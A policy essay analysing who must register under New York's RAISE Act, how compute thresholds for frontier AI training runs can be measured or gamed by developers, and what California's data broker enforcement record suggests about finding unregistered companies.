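Perplexity has one advantage over compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer that trained an equally good model with a tenth of the compute could fall below a compute threshold, while the model's perplexity would stay the same.

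Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

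Kaplan is more convincing about gaming, at least for a legal threshold. A developer can stay outside a perplexity limit by making its model look worse than it is, which is easier than making it look better, as cheating on an ordinary benchmark requires. It could leave the kind of text that the test uses out of pretraining, or end pretraining early and make up the difference with reinforcement learning. A developer could do either for ordinary commercial reasons, so an investigator would struggle to prove that it meant to evade the limit.

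Perplexity figures from different developers aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model looks much more capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but it wouldn't deal with reinforcement learning. Perplexity would be more useful as something registered developers report than as a test of who must register.

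### The RAISE Act's definitions

The New York legislature first passed the act in 2025 with different tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, whatever their revenue. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final amendment, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced computing costs with revenue.

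The 2025 text counted only the cost of the final training run, at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", which left much to the developer's judgment. As prices fell, it would also have gradually covered fewer runs. If a chip cost $1.40 an hour instead of $2, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would cost about $97 million and fall below the cost threshold.

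The bill also counted a distilled model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, as a frontier model if the stronger model was one and the new model cost more than $5 million in computing. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $14 million would have had no duties under the bill. The clause would mostly have added smaller models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, from developers the bill already covered. The final act has no clause on distillation.

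The final definition of "affiliate" covers any person that controls a developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through any number of other companies. The act doesn't define control. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The compute threshold applies to each "person" separately, but the definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two sister companies that trained one model together would probably count as one developer.

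Another is the phrase "initiated the training". A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model or has started to, and who has used or "intends to use" enough compute. A company that starts a run it plans to take past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 becomes a frontier developer when it decides to continue past 10^26, and only its internal plans would record when it decided. "Initiated" probably also covers a company that hires a contractor to train a model for it.

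The definition of a frontier developer doesn't obviously cover a company that buys a finished model. Under the 2025 text, a buyer that acquired full rights to a model also took over the developer's duties. The final act dropped that rule. It still requires a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of a model changes, but a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer and has no statement to renew. Buying the whole company is different, because the developer then becomes the buyer's affiliate.

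Later fine-tuning is the hardest part. Under the act, a model's compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Gluck reads this as a cumulative count. To be a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, "at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. It's unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model counts as having used the compute of the original run.

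Counting the original training run toward a modified model's compute total causes problems, but so does excluding it. If the original run counts, a supermarket chain that spends $10,000 adapting a freely available model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations to answer customers' questions becomes a large frontier developer. If it doesn't count, a company can build on another's work and produce a model well above the threshold without registering. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI address this by generally making a company that modifies a model responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

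New York's final act exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research only if they are in New York State, whereas the 2025 text exempted them everywhere. Many large universities have revenue above $500 million, so Stanford would have to register if it trained a frontier model and offered it to New Yorkers, while Columbia could do the same research without registering. This difference hardly matters while a training run costs $140 million, but it will as prices fall. California's law has no exemption for universities, according to Gluck. New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, without limiting the exemption to research, but a company that used the consortium's computers for its own model would not be covered by that exemption.

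In Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the codified subsection on fines still uses the undefined phrase "large frontier model". The ban on operating without a filing applies to large frontier developers, but the subsection on fines applies to "any person", so only that phrase limits who can be fined. DIGIT could define it by rule before the act takes effect. Other states copying the section should instead write "a frontier model of a large frontier developer".

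### Five companies under the New York test

Five invented companies, all operating in New York, show what the definitions do in practice.

Ashdown is a laboratory with revenue of $20 billion and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has to register, although anyone could find it without a register.

Brindle has $3 billion from investors and no revenue, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It's a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to register. The act still requires it to publish a basic report when it releases a model and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. But the section on penalties refers only to large frontier developers, so the state apparently couldn't fine Brindle for breaking these rules.

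Calloway, which belongs to a retailer with revenue of $90 billion, earned $5 million last year and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Because the retailer controls Calloway, the retailer's revenue counts and Calloway has to register. If the retailer ordered the training run, it may have "initiated" the run and would then have to register too. California would make a data broker's parent and subsidiary file separately if each met the definition, but New York's act has no rule on separate filing.

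Dunmore, with revenue of $800 million, used 10^25 operations to train a model on the outputs of a frontier model. That is a tenth of the act's threshold for registration, and the compute used to train the frontier model doesn't count because Dunmore trained a new model instead of modifying the existing one. Dunmore doesn't have to register even if its model is nearly as capable as Ashdown's.

Eskdale, which has revenue of $600 million, took another company's model, which had used 9 × 10^25 operations, and added 2 × 10^25 of its own. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold of 10^26 for a frontier model. Eskdale will argue that it used only a fifth of the threshold itself. The company that trained the original model was also below the threshold. If Eskdale is right, nobody has to register for a model whose total exceeds it.

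Only Ashdown and Calloway clearly must register. Brindle and Dunmore can lawfully stay off the registry. Whether Eskdale must register is open to dispute, and it will probably decide, without telling anyone, that it does not have to.

### How employers judged their own coverage in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves each employer to decide whether it applies. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer can therefore avoid these requirements by deciding that its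 recruiters give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because some of the other employers may not use such tools or may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing document breaks the law.

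The city's enforcers had much the same trouble. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They couldn't confirm these cases because they couldn't see how each employer weighed its scores either, but the gap suggests that the department didn't check very carefully.

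Candidates rarely know how an employer ranked them, which helps explain the lack of complaints. The public knows even less about a developer's training compute. New York State's thresholds are numbers, which makes them harder to interpret loosely than "substantially assist", and there are far fewer AI developers than employers. But a company in Eskdale's position can still choose between readings, and the present act doesn't require it to tell DIGIT which one it chose.

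### Four safeguards

A legislature can use four safeguards to make it harder for developers to hide their decisions about whether the law covers them. The EU's AI Act has models for three of these safeguards, and New York's definitions provide part of the fourth.

#### A presumption that the company must rebut

Article 51 of the EU act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the test or it learns that the model will. The developer can argue with its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

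A rebuttable presumption lets a legislature set a low threshold while allowing companies above it to show that they shouldn't have to register. It also requires the company, which knows the facts, to produce them. A company wrongly included has to submit a technical report and may face some months of uncertainty, and the agency needs staff who can judge the report. If registering takes only an afternoon, most companies would rather register than argue, so the presumption is most useful when registration also triggers expensive duties.

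#### A duty to file a claimed exemption

The EU act presumes that AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring, are high-risk. A provider can decide that its system isn't, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment before it puts the system on the market (article 6(4)), and it must register itself and the system in an EU database (article 49(2)). The entry includes the ground for the exemption and a short summary of the reasons.

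In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this filing and leaving only the internal document. The Council and the Parliament restored it before adopting the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act. But the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how many providers will file, or how honestly.

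An AI developer's exemption claim could fit on one page. Eskdale would name its model, give both compute figures and explain why it thinks the original run doesn't count. DIGIT could then accept the claim, dispute it or write a rule. Eskdale would spend a few hours of a lawyer's time and lose its privacy on that point. The main weakness is that a company can fail to file the claim as easily as it can fail to register. The duty to file should therefore depend on a simple fact, such as having used 10^25 operations, with the difficult questions left for the form.

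#### Agency power to name companies

Under the EU act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. DIGIT has no equivalent power. The EU act lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

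Naming is the only available test that can reach a company like Dunmore based on what its model does. But an agency can't name a developer it has never heard of. Naming also gives officials discretion that they could use against a company they dislike, though a list of criteria, a hearing and written reasons would limit that. Only the companies named bear the direct burden, but others near the frontier would have to live with the possibility of being named.

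#### An anti-avoidance clause

New York already counts affiliates' revenue and treats people acting in concert as one person. A broader clause would require the agency to ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a developer off the register. Suppose the retailer that owns Calloway sold 55% of it to friendly investors but kept the exclusive right to use its models. Calloway might no longer be an affiliate, though little else would have changed. Under the broader clause, the agency could still treat it as one.

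A clause like this creates some uncertainty for honest companies, since a firm that restructures for tax reasons may worry that officials will suspect another motive. Letting companies ask the agency for a ruling in advance would help. The agency would probably use the clause rarely, because it would have to prove the purpose of an arrangement, usually from internal documents. The clause is useful mainly because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against arrangements meant to avoid registration.

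### An improved test

A drafter could combine these into a test with two parts, counting affiliates and people acting in concert as a single company throughout. To pass the model part, a company must have done at least one of the following:

- trained, commissioned or bought a general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 operations, or started a run meant to exceed that
- added at least 10^25 operations to another company's model and brought the total above 10^26
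- used at least 10^25 operations to train a model mainly on a frontier model's outputs, unless it shows that the result is well behind the frontier

A company meets the size part of the definition if it had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding year or spent more than $100 million on computing to train AI in the current or preceding year. A company that has used 10^25 operations on one model but believes it falls outside either part of the definition files a one-page exemption claim. The agency can name other companies after a hearing.

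| Company | Text passed in 2025 (safety duties, no register) | RAISE Act from 2027 | Improved test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown: rich laboratory, 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Registers | Registers |
| Brindle: no revenue, 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Outside | Registers |
| Calloway: small subsidiary of a giant, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Registers | Registers |
| Dunmore: distiller, 10^25 | Outside, though its model is covered | Outside | Registers or rebuts |
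| Eskdale: adds 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | Outside | Disputed | Registers |

Brindle registers because its training run cost about $420 million. Eskdale registers because it added more than the minimum and earned more than $500 million. The supermarket that spent $10,000 adapting a model does not have to register. Universities would follow the same rules wherever they are.

The improved test would include more companies that pose little danger. The research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025, and there must be many more now. Since training on other models' outputs is common, some mid-sized software companies would have to register or file a rebuttal. This is a minor drawback if companies only have to register. It would be more serious if they also had to pay equal shares of the costs, because $500,000 is a small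 bill for Ashdown but a large one for a company with no revenue. Setting each company's share in proportion to its revenue or computing budget would solve most of this problem.

A distiller with revenue of $30 million would still fall outside the size part of the definition, however capable its model. It would have to file an exemption claim, and the agency could test the model and decide whether to name the company. If the distiller kept its compute to 9 × 10^24 operations, it wouldn't have to file, and the agency would have to find it some other way.

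## Registering large training runs

California lets a new data broker operate for up to 13 months before it has to register. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets the deadline at 31 January "following each year in which a business meets the definition". A firm that starts trading on 2 January 2025 therefore has until 31 January 2026 to register, while one that starts on 31 December 2025 has only 31 days. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration* rules, a firm that was a broker for any part of the previous calendar year must register, even if it closed in November.

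LocateSmarter, an Iowa data analytics company, was a data broker in 2025 and had to register by 31 January 2026. It didn't, and the agency fined it $30,600, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). At the agency's usual $200 a day, the fine would cover 153 days of 2026. It doesn't cover 2025, when the company was already licensing people's data to others.

California has since closed part of this gap. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, a business that becomes a broker after 1 August 2026 must open an account on the deletion platform before it starts operating. The agency approves accounts within two business days, so it learns about the broker right away, even though the broker does not have to register until the following year.

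New York's delay can be longer because its register depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a developer that has already trained a frontier model starts selling access in July 2027 and earns $80 million a month. Its 2027 revenue is $480 million, so it isn't a large frontier developer in 2028. It earns $960 million in 2028 and has to register on 1 January 2029, 18 months after its first sale, when it has already earned $1.44 billion. If the test used any four consecutive quarters, the developer would have to register at the end of March 2028. New York also doesn't give developers a month to file, as California does. The ban on operating without a statement applies from 1 January, before most companies have closed their accounts, so a developer near the threshold has to guess whether it crossed it.

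AI changes a great deal in 18 months. The evaluation group METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year, twelvefold in California's 394 days, and 32-fold in the 18 months of the New York example.

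These figures are fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That puts a year's growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons are much less certain, and the length of the software tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A company's name and address stay accurate for years, whatever its models can do, so the delay matters most if officials are supposed to use the register to learn about the models.

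### From companies to training runs

A training run is harder to find than a company, which lasts from year to year, has an address and usually wants customers. A run lasts a few weeks or months inside a data centre, and the developer may never announce it. A law requiring developers to register runs has to specify what triggers the duty and when the filing is due. It also helps if someone other than the developer can see the run.

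A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On 100,000 H100 chips, that would take 35 days.

### When to file

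Suppose the developer approves this run and reserves the chips on 1 March 2027, starts training on 1 June, finishes on 5 July and releases the model on 1 October.

| Filing rule | Date due | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice, counted from the plan | 15 March | Starts in 11 weeks |
| US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Mid-April | Starts in about 7 weeks |
| At the start | 1 June | Just begun |
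| EU notice, counted from crossing 10^25 operations | 17 June | About half finished |
| On crossing 10^26 operations | 29 June | 83% finished |
| Before release | 1 October | Finished for nearly 3 months |
| Yearly look-back, as in California | 31 January 2028 | Finished for nearly 7 months |

The EU's two-week notice period appears twice because it starts either when a model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The earlier date should usually apply. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the AI Act's recitals assume developers know from the computing they reserve that a model will meet the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the European Commission may expect notice before training ends.

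Knowledge is hard to prove, though. A developer could approve a run in small stages and claim at each one that it didn't know another would follow. Drafters can avoid this argument by tying the deadline to a documented event, such as signing the contract for the chips.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order covered planned as well as current training above 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024, so a duty to report only finished models would have produced almost no reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed implementing the order through quarterly reports, but the proposal never took effect. Companies would have reported very large computing clusters and any run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. A 35-day run could start and finish between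 two quarterly reports, but the six-month forecast would have covered most such runs, since few developers can find 100,000 chips at short notice.

A release date is easy to check because the developer announces it. McKernon and colleagues chose release as the filing point for their registry. New York also requires a report at release. Under the New York State Senate's text, the report must include the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not the training compute. Filing at release is too late for an agency that wants to ask about security during training, and it misses models that a developer keeps for itself.

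Recent proposals would replace filings about single runs with regular reports on all of a company's computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks. Both proposals aim to make it possible to verify a slowdown in AI development, which is far more ambitious than keeping a register. Still, regular reports avoid arguments about when a run started or whether two runs are really one. The drawback is that they require a database entry for every workload, with its owner, chip type, time, code and data.

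A register would need only a notice when the developer reserves the chips, a correction if the planned compute rises substantially, and a final compute figure when the run ends. That's at most a few short forms for a run costing well over $100 million. Some planned runs will never happen, so the agency would have to let developers cancel a notice without treating it as a false statement.

### Counting the operations

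The developer and the agency also have to agree on which operations count. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer can arrange 1.2 × 10^26 operations in several ways that fall below it if the count is narrow.

| Arrangement | Narrow count | Rule that restores the full count | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, one after the other | 6 × 10^25 | Add every run behind the final model | A running total stored with each saved version |
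| Two branches, then merged | 7 × 10^25 | Add all ancestors, counting shared ones once | A family tree of models |
| 20% reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10^25 | Count the model's attempts as well as the adjustments | Logs of internal use that feeds training |
| 25% generating synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 | Count the computing that produced the data | Source model and quantity for each dataset |

Keeping a running total of training compute takes little extra work, since developers already save copies of a model during training and can record the total with each copy. New York already adds later modifications to the original run, so two consecutive runs of 6 × 10^25 operations count as 1.2 × 10^26 if one developer does both. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model had already passed 10^26. A developer could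 have stopped at 6 × 10^25, called the second half fine-tuning and avoided being covered by the bill.

Counting the computing behind a merged model requires better records. A developer can train two copies of a model on different data and then average their parameters, which takes almost no computing. Averaging works poorly unless the copies have a common origin. If the developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a shared ancestor and 5 × 10^25 on each branch, each branch has a total of 7 × 10^25. Adding the two totals gives 1.4 × 10^26, but this counts the ancestor twice, and the correct figure is 1.2 × 10^26. New York's act refers to changes to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, so a developer could argue that only one branch counts. If the developer never merges the branches and just sends each question to the better one, neither model crosses the threshold under any counting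 rule.

When compute thresholds first appeared, people in the field assumed that pretraining took about 99% of training compute, leaving very little for reinforcement learning. By 2025 observers put the later stages of training at 10 to 20% and expected the share to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. New York's act explicitly counts reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which parts of it. Much of the compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, before anything adjusts its parameters. Dean and Larsen class these attempts, along with evaluations and coding agents, as internal inference, meaning a company's own use of its models. A developer that classified its compute this way could leave most of its reinforcement learning out of the training total without hiding anything. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would fix this problem, because it has a column for whether each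 use feeds into training.

Counting every small adjustment to a model would be pointless. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, and by the end of 2024 the website Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. They base this figure on a published formula relating compute to a model's prediction error. Under that formula, a 2% improvement, about the smallest they consider reliably detectable, takes 14.4% more compute.

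The exemption saves a lot of paperwork but leaves a gap near the threshold. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 14% more, and have a model of 1.13 × 10^26 that doesn't count. The paper also acknowledges that some methods greatly improve a model with 1% of its original compute or less. The exemption is reasonable for companies adapting someone else's model, but a developer with a model already close to the threshold should count all the compute it adds.

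Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model. Writing it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters would use 10^25 operations to produce 10 trillion tokens. Under the recitals to the EU act, this computing counts toward the training total. Drafters still have to decide how to count it when one dataset trains several models. If the developer could divide the computing among them, it could lower a large model's total by training a few tiny models on the same data, so the full amount should count toward each model. A developer that gets data from another company may not know the size of the model that wrote it.

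Some methods reduce the computing needed to train a model, so even a complete count comes out low. For example, developers can enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76%. At 76%, the example run would need only 2.9 × 10^25 operations. They want regulators to add such savings back to the count, including multiplying it by up to about ten for models trained on another model's outputs. But their examples of that technique range from a 60% saving to a 50-fold one, so a fixed factor would be badly wrong for many models.

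The EU adds the original model's compute to that of a distilled copy, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can do that for its own models, but if it distilled a competitor's, it would need a figure that the competitor probably keeps secret. It would be simpler for a register to require the developer to name the original model.

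Even a full count is an estimate. The EU accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Developers can work from the hardware, by tracking the use of their chips, or from the model's architecture, as in the six-operations calculation above. The hardware method captures crashed and repeated work more easily, because the chips were running either way. With a 30% margin, the developer in the example could use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, report 9.3 × 10^25, and still be within the permitted error. A state that adopts the same margin and wants every run above 10^26 reported should therefore require a filing for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25.

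### Reports from cloud and data centre operators

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them also has records of their use. The company bills by the hour, so it would know that the developer in the example used 84 million chip-hours. It usually wouldn't know whether the developer was training one model, training twenty, or using a model to answer the public's questions.

A law could still make operators report any customer that has used enough chip time to cross the threshold. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 10^26 operations take at least 28 million chip-hours, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer below the lower figure can't have crossed the threshold on that operator's H100s. Many customers above it will be running popular services without training any models, so a report would be a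 reason to inquire but not evidence of a missing registration.

The 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of large clusters from their owners, and to make cloud companies report foreign customers training large models. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

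Cloud companies object that their customers' use of computing is confidential. They have a point, because a sudden jump in chip-hours can reveal that a developer is training its next model, months before its competitors would otherwise find out. Some of those competitors are cloud companies themselves, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent chips to AI developers and also build models. But cloud companies already have their own customers' billing figures, so the new risk comes from the agency's copy. The statute could limit each report to the customer's name, the period and a broad band of chip-hours, and exempt it from freedom of information requests. Cloud companies would have a stronger objection to a duty to inspect what customers run, because inspection could expose customers' code and data.

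Reports from data centre operators would leave gaps that are hard to close. A developer can split a run among several operators so that each sees too little to report, or rent from an operator in a country that requires no reports. Lower reporting bands would help catch split runs if the agency adds up the figures for each customer and its affiliates. Google, Meta and xAI also do much of their training on hardware they control, so they would file both the registrations and the data centre reports, and the reports would do little to confirm the registrations. Registering large clusters would at least give officials a location and a capacity to compare with a developer's account.

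Operator reports would be most useful for addressing a weakness in the proposals for audited accounts, which is that a company could use computing that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland warns that a company could evade almost any limit this way. Dean and Larsen single out external compute as a way for a company to mislead in its disclosures without explicitly lying, and recommend that companies state that they aren't using it for restricted work. An auditor could check that statement against a cloud company's records.

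### The dispute over compute thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of this effort would be wasted. Developers have a reason to stay just below a threshold, and regulators who know this may feel obliged to audit the developers' training "without any commensurate gain in actual safety or security". Legislators chose 10^26 operations as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research shows that models become catastrophic at that point.

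They also expect training compute to become harder to count. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing that runs it might count as training. A developer might also use its largest model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a small and powerful successor. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor has the same legal status as the larger model, and two states with the same threshold could decide differently.

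Longer reasoning makes the threshold even less reliable. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, within limits. By that estimate, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations could sometimes match the example model. This would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. But the threshold is least reliable for the uses that most worry legislators, such as planning a cyberattack, because the extra compute would cost much less for someone with a single difficult task.

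Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy" but consider it the most suitable basis available. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of the model.

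The guidelines also give the Commission and developers a first filter that doesn't settle whether a model is general-purpose. A general-purpose model should normally have used more than 10^23 operations in training and be able to produce language, or images or video from text. But a model that used 10^24 operations and can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

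A computing threshold is good enough for a register, where a company included by mistake loses an afternoon to paperwork. It still needs adjusting, and the two main criticisms call for opposite adjustments. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer could match the example run of 2027 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2030. A threshold meant to catch every model that capable would have to fall, while one meant to cover only the frontier would probably have to rise as the largest runs grew. A legislature could do both by setting separate thresholds for filing and for the expensive safety duties.

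## Checking for missing companies and false entries

Even if a law clearly defines who must register and when, someone still has to find the companies that don't. Most of the public evidence on how to do this comes from California, whose privacy agency has spent two years looking for unregistered data brokers. In 2026 the agency also began fining brokers that had registered on time but answered a question incorrectly.

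### California's record

CalPrivacy announced a sweep of unregistered brokers in October 2024 and settled with the first two, Growbots and UpLead, the following month. In November 2025 it set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force, which checks whether brokers have registered and whether they obey the state's general privacy law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026). The strike force worked on the cases against ROR Partners, S&P Global and SalesIntel Research.

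CalPrivacy had penalised about fifteen companies under the Delete Act by the end of August 2026, or about twelve if only missed registration deadlines count. National Law Review described the July 2025 fine on Accurate Append as the agency's sixth action against an unregistered broker in a year, and CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists nine more companies since then. Three of those nine had registered on time but were fined for giving a false answer. Frankfurt Kurnit apparently included these three when it counted Cybba as the fourteenth broker penalised for failing to register. SalesIntel, whose fine the agency announced on 1 September, is the fifteenth company. The early cases are less certain, because another tally had reached seven by June 2025, before the Accurate Append decision. It's safest to treat both totals as minimums for December 2026.

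Registration is only part of the agency's work. In November it fined the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million under the general privacy law, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

California charges a fixed $200 a day, so anyone can use a fine to work out roughly how long the company was missing from the registry. Some published totals also include the registration fee, which the table leaves out. For example, Barnes & Thornburg put ROR Partners' fine at $56,600, which is the $50,000 fine in CalPrivacy's order plus the $6,600 fee for 2025.

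| Company | Deadline missed | Days covered by the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate Append | January 2024 | 277 |
| ROR Partners | January 2025 | 250 |
| Datamasters | January 2025 | 225 |
| S&P Global | January 2025 | 313 |
| Cybba | January 2025 | 262 |
| SalesIntel Research | January 2025 | 182 |
| LocateSmarter | January 2026 | 153 |

The median absence is 250 days, or about eight months. LocateSmarter's true figure is higher, since it still hadn't registered when the agency ordered it to in August, but correcting that figure wouldn't change the median. The table also leaves out brokers that CalPrivacy never caught, so the typical absence is probably longer.

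Most brokers that miss a deadline seem to escape a public penalty. By the estimate from the three state registers, about 130 brokers were missing from California's register in April 2025. CalPrivacy has announced five fines for missing that January's deadline, or about 4% of that number. The 130 is rough and includes some companies that had no duty to register. More fines may follow, because SalesIntel's settlement came about 13 months after the period its fine covers. Even so, the chance of a fine has been low, though it may be rising now that the agency has a team for this work.

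### Texas, Vermont and Oregon

In June 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sent letters to more than 100 companies, telling them that they appeared to be data brokers and hadn't registered. In January 2025 he sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, mainly over driving data they collected through software inside other companies' phone apps. The suit also claimed that they had broken the state's data broker law by failing to register.

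A letter costs the state almost nothing, and it suits a company that has never heard of the law. But the letters clearly didn't fill Texas's register, which ten months later still held fewer than half of the brokers on California's and Oregon's registers. Some of the difference comes from Texas's narrower definition at the time. The letters may have helped, but nobody has published a count from before they went out.

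In 2020 Vermont's Attorney General sued Clearview AI, which sells face recognition built on photographs from the internet, partly under the state's data broker law. This is the best-known suit under that law, but Clearview had already registered, and the dispute was about how it had obtained the photographs. It is unclear whether Vermont or Oregon has ever penalised a company just for failing to register.

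### How investigators find unregistered brokers

CalPrivacy's orders seldom explain what first drew its attention to a company. Its *In the Matter of Cybba, Inc* (2026) records only that Cybba missed the deadline, that the agency therefore opened an investigation, and that Cybba registered after the agency contacted it. Accurate Append also registered only after an investigation began, according to Orrick's *CPPA fines data broker for failing to register under the Delete Act* (2025).

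The easiest way to find missing companies is to check other states' registers. In 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF gave California's enforcers a list of 291 brokers missing from the state's register, including SalesIntel. SalesIntel's fine covers the period up to 1 August, some weeks after the groups published, so the list may have prompted the inquiry. SalesIntel's case number for 2025 is also close to Cybba's (221 and 228), which suggests that the agency opened the two cases close together, as it would if staff were working through a list.

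An agency can also find missing companies by comparing its register with the previous year's. According to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026), S&P Global meant to register in January 2025 and believed that it had. It was missing from the register for 313 days before CalPrivacy contacted it, and then it registered promptly. If a broker that missed the deadline was on the previous year's list, the agency could find it on 1 February using a spreadsheet and send it an email.

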